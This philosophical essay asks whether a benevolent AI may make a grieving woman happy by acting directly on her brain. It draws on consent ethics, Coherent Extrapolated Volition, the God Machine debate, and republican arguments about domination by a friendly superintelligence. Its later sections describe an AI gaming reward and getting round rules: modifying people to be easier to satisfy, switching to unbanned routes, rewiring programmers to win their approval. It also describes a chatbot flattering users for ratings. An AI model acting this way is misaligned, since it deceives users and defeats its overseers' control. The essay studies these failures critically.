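The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about "transformative experiences", which radically change what a person knows or who they are, including what they care about most. It may be impossible to understand such an experience before having it. Permanent bliss would probably be transformative in both ways. Nobody knows what it is like, and Ana would have to decide about it using values that it might change.

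If informed consent required knowing what an experience will be like, nobody could consent to permanent bliss. But then nobody could make an informed decision to become a parent either, which suggests the requirement is too strong. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything they should have been told. Other philosophers think it is enough that the person had a fair opportunity to understand, or that they know how little they understand and want to go ahead anyway.

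Ana can understand the most important facts about permanent bliss without having felt it. The AI would act on her brain, she would feel wonderful whatever happened, nobody has lived like this for long, and she might never want to stop. If she understands all this and still accepts, she is knowingly taking a gamble. People are entitled to take such gambles with their own lives, but this one is unusually hard to get out of, because if she is wrong, the bliss may prevent her from noticing or caring.

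A short trial would help Ana decide, though less than it might seem. She would learn what an hour of bliss is like, but not whether the feeling would fade after a year or what it would do to her friendships. The trial could also leave her craving more, and so less able to decide well despite knowing more about bliss.

### Later endorsement and the anti-wirehead

Some people think the AI needn't meet these conditions because Ana will be glad afterwards. A similar argument may soon arise in medicine, since algorithms might reliably predict that a patient who refuses a treatment would be glad to have had it.

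Sotala replies that an AI that can rewire a person's brain can also make that person approve of the result. He imagines an "anti-wirehead", someone rewired to feel excruciating pain but also to want to stay that way. If the pain stops, they compulsively try to get it back. They tell anyone who asks that they were wrong to refuse the procedure. Few people would conclude that it was all right to do this to them.

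Since wanting and liking are separate, an AI could make Ana want either bliss or agony to continue. If her later endorsement were enough to justify a change, the AI could justify making her blissful or miserable in the same way, by making her approve.

Defenders of later endorsement could require that the person also feel good. This rules out the anti-wirehead, but her good feeling then provides most of the justification, and her approval adds little. The added requirement also still allows opposite changes. The AI could make Ana devote her life to her brother's memory or forget him within a week, and she would endorse either one as long as the AI made her happy and content with the result.

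Yet later endorsement does sometimes seem to count. In a case from the comments on Sotala's post, someone who doesn't want to try sushi gives in to a friend, loves it and eats it all the time afterwards. We would naturally say they had been wrong about sushi. Another commenter explained how wireheading differs. The person who refused sushi wrongly expected to dislike it. People who refuse wireheading usually expect it to feel wonderful, and they may well be right, so enjoying it wouldn't show that they had made a mistake.

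The sushi eater's approval is also better evidence because the friend only provided the sushi, and the eater judged it with the same tastes as before. An AI that changed Ana's brain could produce her approval too, just as it could make her feel like herself. Even sincere approval, given later, isn't permission. If someone borrows your car without asking and you later say you don't mind, you have forgiven them, but they still should have asked.

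Sotala's title overstates the argument. People can be wrong about what they want, and he accepted in the comments that we ordinarily talk this way. The argument requires only the weaker claim that wanting something after a change to your brain doesn't show that you were wrong not to want it before.

One commenter suggested getting to bliss in small steps. You would probably welcome a slight improvement to your mood, then another, until you were just short of complete wireheading and saw no reason to stop. If Ana agreed to each step, understood it and remained free to refuse the next, it would be difficult to object that the AI had ignored her wishes. But she would be giving permission one step at a time, so the AI couldn't skip to the end just because it predicted that she would agree to every step on the way.

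### Replacing what a person wants

A 2024 forum argument uses an example, adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson, of a pill that replaces a person's desires. A man loves his spouse, friends and family, his work in philosophy, and mountain biking. He is happy and most of his desires are satisfied. If he takes the pill, he will abandon all these people and pursuits and spend his life reading about science. He will be even happier, and even more of his desires will be satisfied. Unlike a user of the experience machine, he will have no false beliefs about any of this.

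If a person's good consists only in feeling happy or having satisfied desires, the pill is good for him even if he hates the idea of taking it. John Rawls objected that theories like this treat people as "bare persons", who are ready to give up any attachment if they expect more satisfaction overall. The 2024 argument is that taking the pill could be worse for the man if he would rather honour his attachments.

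Desire theorists have to decide whether the new desires count. Suppose that without the pill, his present desires would get 60 units of satisfaction. With it, they would get 10, but the new ones would get 90. If all desires count equally, he should take the pill, because 100 is more than 60. If only his present desires count, he should refuse, because 10 is less than 60. If new desires count half as much as present ones, the pill's total is 10 + 45 = 55, so he should still refuse, though he should accept a strong enough pill.

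The problem remains even if we give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, because the pill could replace those desires too. The man might end up as deeply committed to a life of reading as he was to his marriage.

An AI that aimed at a person's good shouldn't count only his present desires. A twenty-year-old may not care about being healthy at sixty, but he will when he gets there. A better rule is to count the desires a person will have whatever the AI does. This includes the twenty-year-old's later wish to be healthy but excludes desires that only the pill would create. The rule also explains why we can overrule a child who refuses a vaccination but not the man who refuses the pill. The child will care about what she is refusing anyway, but the man will care only if he takes the pill.

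Under this rule, coming to love someone new can still count as a gain. If the AI introduced Ana to a man she grew to love, her desire to be with him wouldn't count in favour of the introduction, because she wouldn't otherwise have had it. But he would also satisfy her existing desire for company, which does count. The rule gives the AI a reason to help her find new attachments that satisfy what she already wants, but no reason to weaken her attachment to her brother just so that she has fewer unsatisfied desires.

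If Ana herself wanted to care less about her brother, that present desire would count. Many people would like to be rid of a hopeless love or a fear of flying. In that case, Ana's consent would waive her rights and also be evidence that the change was good for her.

### What Ana would want if she knew more

When a patient arrives at hospital unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, doctors treat her anyway. Some bioethicists justify this by hypothetical consent, the idea that she would have agreed if she had been able to. An AI might argue that Ana would also agree to direct happiness if she knew what it was like.

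The forum writer Wei Dai made a careful version of this suggestion. He thought a Friendly AI could work out what you would prefer if you knew how wireheading felt, and might tell you that you would choose it. Sotala first took him to mean that our wireheaded selves would approve, but later corrected this. The anti-wirehead case doesn't refute Wei Dai's argument, because someone who knew how the agony felt would refuse it.

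Wei Dai compared the AI's advice to advice about ice cream. You have to choose between two flavours you have never tasted, and you pick the red one because you like red. The AI tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted, so you switch. He thinks a change of mind is acceptable when it comes from learning something new or correcting a mistake, but not when it comes from brain damage. Deliberate changes to the brain could be acceptable or unacceptable.

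Sotala agreed about the ice cream but thought wireheading was different. You switch flavours because you wanted the tastier one all along. Someone who wants the best ice cream that isn't blue wouldn't switch to a blue one, even if it was tastier. Similarly, a person may want the best life without wireheading, even though they already know in the abstract that wireheading would feel better than anything else.

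Wei Dai replied that people don't know how good "the best feeling" is. Sotala doubted that an AI could teach them this without changing what they want. Remembering happiness doesn't make a person happy again. Depending on what they associate with the memory, they may long for that happiness, feel sad that it is over, or feel nothing much. If the AI gave Ana a memory of bliss with no emotional pull, she would have little reason to change her mind. If the AI added longing to the memory, it would change what she wants as well as inform her.

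This objection is good but may not cover every case. When someone tastes a food for the first time, they learn how good it is and start to want it at the same time, and we don't usually call this manipulation. So some people might change their minds about wireheading just because they had learned what it was like. Sotala conceded that information about how good it was might sway a few.

Even if the AI is right about what Ana would choose, it should tell her and let her decide. You may be sure your neighbour would lend you her ladder, but if she is standing in her garden, you should still ask. Wei Dai didn't disagree. He said he had never proposed wireheading anyone by force, and had argued only that people who haven't tried it shouldn't be so sure they don't want it.

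*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) developed a much more ambitious version of hypothetical consent. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed that an AI should work out the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together for longer. The AI would then act on these wishes where they agreed.

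Yudkowsky distinguished volitions by their distance from what the person thinks now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance because he would agree that he wanted it as soon as someone told him it held the diamond. At a medium distance, a person would agree only after a long education, and at a long distance they would find their own volition incomprehensible. If Ana understands the AI's case for direct happiness and still refuses, her supposed wish for it isn't at a short distance.

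Yudkowsky thought that people who want to help a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. His reasons were that humans predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. He warned that a powerful AI needs different precautions. The first reason would not apply to an AI that predicted Ana perfectly, but the AI would still be acting on its prediction of her answer when she had given a different one.

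He also thought the AI should listen to a distant "no" more readily than to a distant "yes". If our wise future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have. The encyclopedia describes a similar asymmetry in medicine, where a patient's refusal can be binding even if she isn't informed or competent enough to give valid consent. So a prediction that Ana would come to want bliss can't override her refusal, but a prediction that she would regret it could be a good reason to hold back even if she asked for it.

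It may also be unclear what someone would want if they knew more. A commenter on Sotala's post argued that this depends on the order in which a person learns things and the associations they form. Ana might end up wanting bliss if she read Bentham before Nozick, but refusing it if she read them in the other order. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a modern computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game would turn out. Education might give the hunter-gatherer the scientist's interests, but it is doubtful that the hunter-gatherer wanted to know about the game all along. Yudkowsky allowed for such uncertainty by having the AI leave options open where its predictions of what people would want diverge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends his proposal only to people who are extremely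 confident that they can align an AI with a goal this complicated.

### Deciding for someone who can't

When a patient isn't competent to consent, doctors follow any instructions the patient left in advance or ask a proxy, often a relative. Grief doesn't normally make a person incompetent, so nobody should decide for Ana just because she is grieving. But she could become so depressed that she can no longer weigh her options.

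The commenter who suggested reaching bliss in small steps thought an AI would be right to wirehead people who refuse, just as it would be right to cure a depressed patient. The comparison is poor because someone can refuse wireheading after thinking clearly about it, and most depressed people can also make their own decisions. Another commenter, who held that rewiring a brain is acceptable only with prior informed consent, proposed a better rule for people who can't give it. The AI should first repair whatever prevents them from deciding, and then ask them.

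The AI could lift Ana's mood just enough for her to think clearly, then stop and ask what she wants. This approach would let it treat her without prior consent, but not go on to make her permanently blissful. However, the AI would also be choosing the mood in which she answers, and if it made her slightly too cheerful, she might agree to anything. The safest choice is probably her usual mood before she became ill, since that depends on her history and not on the answer the AI is aiming for.

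Someone other than the AI should also check that she can't decide. If the AI both judged her incompetent and acted as her proxy, it would be giving itself permission. A friend or relative who knew her well would be a better proxy, and could consider what she would have said before the depression. Instructions she had written herself would be better still. For example, she might have agreed to a month of stimulation if she ever stopped eating, but ruled out any change to her feelings for her brother.

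An infant has no earlier wishes to consult, so a proxy must decide based on what would be good for the child. Parents already make decisions that affect their children's temperament for life, and it would be strange to forbid them from sparing a child a strong tendency to depression. A somewhat higher baseline level of happiness might also be acceptable, since the child could grow up, think about it and ask the AI to change it. Permanent bliss is much harder to justify, because the child might never be able to want anything else.

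## Freedom under a benevolent controller

The objections so far have been that the AI might leave Ana worse off, deceive her, or act without valid permission. Some philosophers think that even if the AI never made a mistake and Ana did gain, she would still lose something, because a person under another's control is less free, however kind the controller is. They have mostly argued about technology that would make people behave better, so it isn't obvious which of their points apply to making people happier.

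### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that monitors everyone's mind and can alter it within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, but not lesser ones such as cheating on taxes. If someone is about to decide to kill, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

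Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that the machine would restrict freedom only "to a small extent". They compare it to the law, which also restricts people without making them slaves. They admit that the machine goes further, because people can break a law and risk punishment, whereas the machine would make murder impossible. They also regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse, which is why the machine does not prevent petty theft.

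They also argue that people still act freely if the machine never has to stop them. Say you find a wallet and decide to return it. Unknown to you, your brain contains a mechanism that would have forced this decision if you had been about to keep the money. Since the mechanism stayed idle, you decided for the same reasons as anyone else and deserve the same credit. Likewise, a person who wants to stay in a room stays there freely, even if someone has secretly locked the door.

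The bioethicist John Harris disagrees. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) describes a person whose passport officials have secretly cancelled. The person is proud of the passport and feels reassured by it, but never tries to travel and so never finds out. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that this person had lost nothing. He would say the same if the God Machine erased his ability to speak Italian while he slept and he died without ever trying to speak it again.

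Both sides can be right. The person in the locked room stays by choice but isn't free to leave. An idle mechanism can likewise leave you in charge of every choice you make while taking away others you might have made. How much that matters depends on what you can no longer do. Most of us would mind losing the freedom to travel even if we never used it, but would find it hard to regret losing the ability to torture someone.

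### A machine that prevents unhappiness

A happiness machine could use the same technology to alter a person's brain whenever they were about to become unhappy, so that they felt fine instead. This machine would be much harder to defend than the God Machine.

Most people never come close to committing murder, so the God Machine would never intervene in their lives. But everyone is sometimes sad. If Ana's mood would otherwise fall below neutral for two hours a day, the happiness machine would act on her brain for 730 hours a year. The defence that the machine stays idle wouldn't apply to those hours, because she would be feeling what it made her feel.

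The God Machine also protects victims, and Savulescu and Persson argued that this outweighs any freedom people lose by becoming unable to commit serious crimes. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, notes that they appeal to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others. But Mill denied that a person's own good was a sufficient reason to restrict their liberty, and Ana's grief mainly hurts Ana. Savulescu and Persson could still reply that severe misery justifies interference, whoever suffers it, but someone can support the God Machine without accepting that further claim.

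### The freedom to fall

Besides objecting to imaginary machines, Harris criticises proposals to make people more moral by changing their emotions directly, for example with a drug that weakens an aversion to people of another race (*Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, 2010). He borrows a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God describes humans as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". People can know what is good and still fail to do it, and Harris thinks this is what makes them free. If they couldn't do wrong, doing right wouldn't be a choice, and there would be no virtue in it. He prefers upbringing, education and anything that improves people's thinking in general.

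"Directly" has a different meaning in this debate. An intervention changes an emotion directly if it doesn't work by making the person's beliefs or reasoning more accurate. Douglas (2011) points out in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that this covers some ordinary behaviour. A man who keeps cheating on his partners might stay away from the bars where he feels tempted. Avoiding them doesn't correct a false belief, but few people would say it was wrong. Ana does something similar if she avoids her brother's street for a while.

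Douglas finds three concerns in Harris's paper and replies to each. His main example is a judge who knows that his racist upbringing still biases him against African-American defendants and who could take a drug to reduce the bias.

One concern is that the drug wouldn't work. Harris thinks prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so the remedy is to correct them. Douglas replies that a treatment doesn't have to act on the cause of a problem. Painkillers reduce pain without curing the injury, and gradual exposure can reduce a fear of spiders without changing what the person believes about them. The same reply applies to happiness. Ana's grief depends on her belief that her brother is dead, but an AI could lift the grief without changing the belief. Education would help her less than it would help the judge, because her belief is true. It could correct only mistakes, such as blaming herself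 for his death.

Another concern is losing the freedom to fall. Douglas replies that the judge's drug would remove an obstacle to doing what he already thinks is right, which seems to make him freer. Improving Ana's mood could also make her freer if she were too depressed to get out of bed. But this wouldn't justify permanent bliss, and neither does the case for restoring her ability to respond to good news.

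Douglas adds that even a real loss of freedom may be worth accepting. For example, you should stop someone from committing murder, although this restricts their freedom to do evil. Like the case for the God Machine, this argument applies poorly to a benevolent AI that controls people's emotions, because stopping a murder protects someone other than the person whose freedom is restricted.

The freedom to fall only partly carries over to emotions. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* observes that Harris connects this freedom with virtue and autonomy. Virtue has no obvious counterpart here. Someone who gets up and looks after her children while grieving may deserve a lot of credit, but it would be perverse to keep her grieving so that she could earn it. Autonomy is more relevant, even though people don't choose their moods the way they choose whether to steal. Ana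 can decide to phone a friend when she is low, or spend an evening looking at old photographs and let herself be sad. If the AI fixed her mood, these decisions would no longer affect how she felt.

Douglas takes most seriously the remaining concern that attempts to improve people's emotions could make them worse. Harris draws on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" and asks whether we could have the feelings that morality requires without a strong aversion to someone who tortured a person we love. A drug that weakened aversions in general would weaken this one too. Douglas agrees that the emotions would need fine-tuning to the person and the situation. He also concedes that the history is worrying, including lobotomies and the use of brain stimulation to "cure" homosexuality. But doctors often use imprecise treatments, and we expect them to be careful, not to stop treating people.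 He concludes that Harris has shown only that changing emotions directly is sometimes wrong.

A highly competent AI could avoid such accidents. It could relieve Ana's grief while leaving her capacity for moral outrage intact. However, if part of loving someone is being disposed to grieve for them, even a perfectly precise AI could not remove that disposition without removing some of the love.

### Kind masters

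These arguments are all about what happens when someone interferes with a person's mind. But according to the republican theory of freedom, a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a slave whose kind master could thwart all his plans but lets him live as he likes. Most people would say the slave still isn't free, because he can do what he wants only as long as his master allows it.

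Pettit calls this domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent interfering to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. A tax isn't arbitrary if taxpayers can challenge it effectively, even if some dislike it.

In a 2013 reply to Savulescu and Persson, Sparrow applied this idea to the God Machine. The techniques the machine uses to stop murderers would also let it control everyone else's motives, so it dominates even the people whose motives it never changes. He concluded that it removes their freedom altogether, not just their freedom to do wrong.

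Harris asked who could challenge or review the machine's decisions. Persson and Savulescu answered that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents and settle borderline cases, but some acts, such as killing innocent people who don't consent, would always be forbidden. If members were about to vote to allow one of these acts, the machine would change their minds. This may be tolerable when the vote is about legalising murder. A happiness machine with the same protection would be much worse, because it would change the minds of people who had decided they no longer wanted it.

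Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, extends the argument to any superintelligent AI. The title answers a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow's argument has roughly this form:

1. A superintelligent AI would have the power to interfere in people's choices as it pleased.
2. People couldn't check this power, because the AI could outwit them.
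3. People who are subject to a power they can't check are unfree, even if its holder treats them well.
4. So people would be unfree under a superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.

The first two premises are close to the thought experiment's assumptions about a benevolent AI at its most powerful, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to deny the third.

They might say that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and do it, like a civil servant. Sparrow replies that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can stop it when its reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that consulted Ana about her mood would treat her courteously, but she couldn't make it accept her answer.

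Sparrow admits that an AI certain never to want to harm anyone pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree under it, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a being whose desires were fixed in this way would be a genuine agent.

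*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes a case that suggests a different view, though the paper is about digital copies of brains and does not reply to Sparrow. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar remotely kill the child or alter the child's personality, moods and emotions. In Balthasar's world, everyone can be relied on to do what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, because there is no risk of abuse, but that accepting would be wrong in a world of cruel people. He concludes that whether we may put someone in another person's power depends largely on what we can expect that person to do with it.

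The example doesn't show that the child would be free. Without the genie, the child would never have lived, and a life in someone else's power can be worth having. Chomanski grants that such extreme vulnerability would be bad for an adult if it went on indefinitely, other things being equal. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. The two views are therefore closer than they seem, and the remaining question is how bad it is to live under a power that nobody will misuse.

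Living under a benevolent controller is probably less bad than Sparrow suggests. He says that people would try to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners, and might find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. Real slaves had to live like this because their masters could turn on them at any time. People who knew that the AI would never turn on them would have little reason to flatter or fear it. They could reasonably mind that they controlled their own lives only because the AI let them, but this isn't as bad as living in fear.

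### Power over circumstances and the senses

Whether the AI dominates Ana doesn't depend on how the AI makes her happy. An AI that could find her a job could also get her fired, and one that controlled what she saw could terrify her as easily as comfort her. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, describe the "godlike powers" of a person who runs a simulated world and could adjust its inhabitants' psychology, send them disasters, or return their world to an earlier saved state. Even without power over their psychology, this person would dominate them.

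For Pettit, the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, so an AI that has never altered anyone's mood already dominates everyone whose mood it could alter. If it merely chose to obey a rule against direct happiness, it would keep all its power. If its design made it unable to act directly on brains, people would gain some freedom, but it could still control their jobs, their friendships and what they believed. The republican argument therefore supports checking the AI's power as a whole or, as Sparrow concludes, halting research that might lead to a superintelligence. It gives no reason to treat direct happiness differently from the other routes.

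The argument doesn't count against direct happiness that people produce in themselves. In his reply to Savulescu and Persson, Sparrow makes an exception for people who use drugs to change their own feelings. He thinks that, at worst, an earlier self is tyrannising a later one, and that people have a right to do this within limits. Ana could use a device to lift her own mood without coming under anyone else's power, provided the AI couldn't take it over.

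### Losing the resentment needed to object

Acting on people's emotions threatens their freedom in a way that changing their circumstances doesn't. To contest what someone has done to them, people have to know about it and mind it. If the AI got Ana a job by sabotaging another candidate, she could be furious when she found out. But if it had also controlled her mood, she might learn the same facts and feel no anger. People normally resent being treated with ill will or indifference, and that resentment moves them to complain, resist and ask others for help.

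Losing it would matter even more if everyone did, because citizens can check a government only if enough of them are angry or worried enough to act. Sparrow warns that authoritarian regimes could use mood-altering technology to make people docile, and thinks this would probably be easier than making them act for the right reasons. A benevolent AI could also make people docile as a side effect of making them happy.

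Direct happiness would also make domination harder to detect. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow explains that the test shows whether people feel dominated, which is a guide to whether they are dominated only if they tend to perceive their relationships accurately. If the AI made Ana feel secure and content, she would pass the test however much power it had over her.

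People can object without being angry. The woman who felt euphoric during brain stimulation could still think normally, and Ana might calmly judge that the AI had wronged her and ask it to stop. But objecting takes effort and often has drawbacks, and people seldom keep it up over something that doesn't bother them, so Ana would be more likely to notice the wrong and do nothing about it.

A better reply is that the AI could lift her grief without affecting her capacity for resentment. If so, the argument wouldn't count against doing it. The argument is strongest against happiness that nothing can disturb, and hardly applies to a small improvement in mood that leaves her able to get angry, including at the AI.

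The argument also doesn't favour every kind of indirect happiness. Ana can't resent a simulation she doesn't know about, but if the AI changes her circumstances openly, or shows her a simulation that she knows is one, she can still find out what it did and resent it.

### Relieving someone who refuses

A paternalist thinks it can be right to interfere with people against their will for their own good. Imagine a man who has been in unbearable misery for years, and nothing has helped. He understands that the AI could end his misery without side effects, but he refuses. A paternalist will say that his freedom is worth very little to him while he is in constant agony, and that an AI that respected his refusal would put a principle above his well-being. The bioethicist David DeGrazia, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, makes a similar point about moral improvement: "we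 should not exaggerate the value of freedom".

He may refuse because of the misery itself, for instance if it makes him believe that nothing could ever help. In that case, he may not be competent to decide. The case is harder if he is thinking clearly. Perhaps he caused an accident in which a child died, and believes he ought to suffer for it.

Harris describes a case that counts against the paternalist. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. In Harris's case, the God Machine secretly replaces one such person's painkillers with sugar pills, and the person dies naturally without ever trying to use them. A paternalist might say the machine was protecting this person. Harris thinks it took away their freedom to decide when and how to die, and it does seem to have wronged them. But a paternalist can condemn the machine for removing a way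 out of suffering and still want the AI to relieve the man's suffering.

The case for helping him against his will is strong, but it depends on how bad his misery is. Once he can bear his life, the AI has no further reason to override him, so it can't go on to make him blissful. The argument also doesn't apply to Ana while her grief is painful but bearable.

It also matters who decides that his misery is unbearable, since he has borne it for years and is willing to go on. Many countries let doctors treat some severely ill psychiatric patients against their will, but the patients can usually appeal to a court or tribunal. The man should have a similar right to appeal to people the AI can't overrule, which is possible only if the AI isn't all-powerful. The treatment should also leave him able to resent it, because, as with the anti-wirehead, approval that the AI had produced would be no evidence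 that the AI was right. If he is angry with the AI afterwards, he can then complain to a tribunal.

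## What rule to give the AI, and how each rule could fail

A tribunal can hear complaints only after the AI has acted. Anyone building a benevolent AI would also want to settle beforehand what it may do to people's feelings. The arguments so far suggest four options:

- A brain ban. The AI may never act directly on anyone's emotions.
- A consent rule. The AI may act directly on a person's emotions, but only if the person consents.
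- An influence rule. The AI may never influence people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasons, whether it works on their brains or through their senses.
- Aims only. The AI has no special rule about emotions, and its builders rely on giving it the correct aims.

Four cases show how the rules differ. In the first, a man is about to kill himself and refuses help. In the second, Ana understands what direct happiness is and asks the AI to cure her grief with it. In the third, the AI secretly puts Ana in a simulated world where her brother is alive. In the fourth, a chatbot tells a user that his dull novel is brilliant, because people who hear this give the chatbot better ratings.

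| | Brain ban | Consent rule | Influence rule | Aims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal man who refuses help | The AI may talk to him, call for help or lie to him | The same, and it may stimulate his brain if he competently agrees | It may talk to him honestly and call for help | It does whatever is best for him, whether or not he agrees |
| Ana asks for a cure for grief | It must refuse | It may cure her | It must refuse, because an electrode bypasses her reasons | It cures her if that would be good for her |
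| Undisclosed simulation | Allowed | Allowed, because it doesn't act directly on her emotions | Forbidden | Allowed if it would be good for her |
| Flattering chatbot | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if false praise is bad for the user |

The brain ban and the consent rule both allow the simulation and the flattery, because they cover only direct action on emotions. The builders could extend the consent rule to everything that affects a person's mood, but then the AI would need Ana's permission to tell her a joke.

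The influence rule handles those two cases well but is too strict about Ana's request. Taken literally, it would also stop the AI from giving a surgical patient an anaesthetic, since the drug doesn't work by giving him reasons. The obvious fix is to let people waive the rule's protection by consenting. The revised rule lets Ana have her cure and still forbids the secret simulation.

None of the first three rules lets the AI stimulate the suicidal man's brain against his will, even if talking fails and nobody can reach him in time. Many people would want an exception for emergencies, perhaps one that lets the AI lift his mood just enough for him to think clearly, then requires it to ask for his consent. The consent rule would also allow a case one forum writer imagined, in which an AI that had to respect people's will and keep them from hurting themselves offered wireheading to anyone who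 threatened suicide. People could refuse, but they would get the offer when they were least able to weigh it.

An AI guided by its aims alone will get every case right if it knows what is good for people and cares about it. But its builders would have to specify what is good for people, and the best-known early attempt to do so went wrong.

### Hibbard's proposal

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding AIs for signs of happiness, such as smiles. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the dispute with Yudkowsky that followed.

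Yudkowsky imagined training a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. The network might also class a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. An AI that pursued whatever the network classed as a smile could seem to work well while it was weak, because pleasing people would be the easiest way to get smiles. Once it could build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

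Hibbard answered in 2006 that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that even a million training examples might not rule out the molecular faces if none of them contained one. If the builders did rule them out, the AI would make as many real smiling faces as the available matter allowed.

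Hibbard later found a different mistake in his own idea. By 2008 he had restated the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", which the AI would learn to recognise. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces, but said his admission had made it moot.

The error that Hibbard admitted is more worrying than the one Yudkowsky described, because it can happen even if the AI misidentifies nothing. If the AI lowered Ana's standards until any life satisfied her, she really would be satisfied for as long as the change lasted. A better detector of life satisfaction wouldn't help, because it would correctly report that she was satisfied. The mistake is rewarding the AI for the result without restricting how it gets there.

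### Banning one route after another

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". The AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. An AI told to make us smile might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins. If its builders forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make us happy instead, it might again put electrodes in our pleasure centres.

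Ana's four routes work in the same way. Suppose the AI aims only to maximise her happiness, and drop the stipulation that every route makes her equally happy. Acting on her brain would give her 100 units, the simulation 90, changing what she cares about 80, and helping her find company and work 30. With no rule, the AI acts on her brain. If the builders ban that, it moves to the simulation, which gives her only 10 units less. If they then forbid deception, it changes what she cares about by weakening her attachment to her brother. Only when all three routes are blocked does it help her find company and work, which is what most people would have wanted from the start. Blocking only the first route may leave Ana worse off than having no rule, if the simulation is worse for her than direct happiness.

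The AI could also look for gaps in a ban. If the rule forbids electrodes, the AI might use a magnetic pulse, and if the rule forbids anything that acts on the brain without going through the senses, it might use a scent that makes people cheerful. A ban broad enough to cover all of these might also forbid harmless acts such as baking bread, because the smell can cheer people up.

A ban is much safer when the AI has no aim that the ban obstructs. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues for building AI systems that follow instructions safely rather than pursue long-term aims of their own. The motivation to reject certain options matters most in such systems, and the essay claims that getting it right leaves much more room for error than getting long-term aims right. An AI with no ambition to maximise Ana's happiness wouldn't look for the next-best way to do so when one was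 banned. It would also do less for her, since it would wait for her to ask.

### Whether an intelligent AI would see the absurdity

Loosemore thinks stories like Bostrom's are incoherent. One of his examples comes from Muehlhauser, who wrote that a superintelligence programmed to maximise happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so he finds it odd to call an AI that proposes it superintelligent. He later explained that he was objecting to an AI that forces this on people while they scream in protest. He regards voluntary wireheading as a serious open question.

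Loosemore argues that any intelligent AI would know it could be wrong. It would know that its abstract concepts don't fit the world exactly, that new information can overturn its conclusions, and that it has to cut its reasoning short when it runs out of time or memory. If its programmers told it that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip resulted from a design error, the story could continue only if the AI replied that it didn't care. This assumes that the AI can't consider that its own reasoning is mistaken, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that an AI built this way would notice that the doctrine contradicts what it knows about its own fallibility, and would redesign itself to take more of the context into account. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a forum version of the paper, he says only that the result would "probably"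 be safer.

Critics on the forum answered that the AI might understand its programmers perfectly and still carry on. Loosemore's list of ways to be wrong mostly concerns beliefs. If an AI believes the drip will make people happy and then finds out that it will make them sick, it has a reason to change its mind. But an AI whose goal is pleasant feeling may be right that the drip produces it. If it learns that the programmers meant something else, it has a reason to stop only if it already aims to do what they meant. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who learn this don't conclude that they should stop using contraception.

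Loosemore's stronger reply is that the builders could program the AI to check its plans with them. Yudkowsky agreed that checking was a very good idea, but worried that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone before asking.

Both can be right, because they have different instructions in mind. If the AI is told to maximise approval, rewiring the programmers is a good way to get it. But if the AI may not act without approval, it would have to ask the programmers before rewiring them, and they would refuse. Loosemore's point therefore supports a constraint, though he offers it as a reason to think the AI's intelligence will keep it safe. The constraint also has to cover how the AI seeks approval, or the AI could persuade the programmers to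 approve anything.

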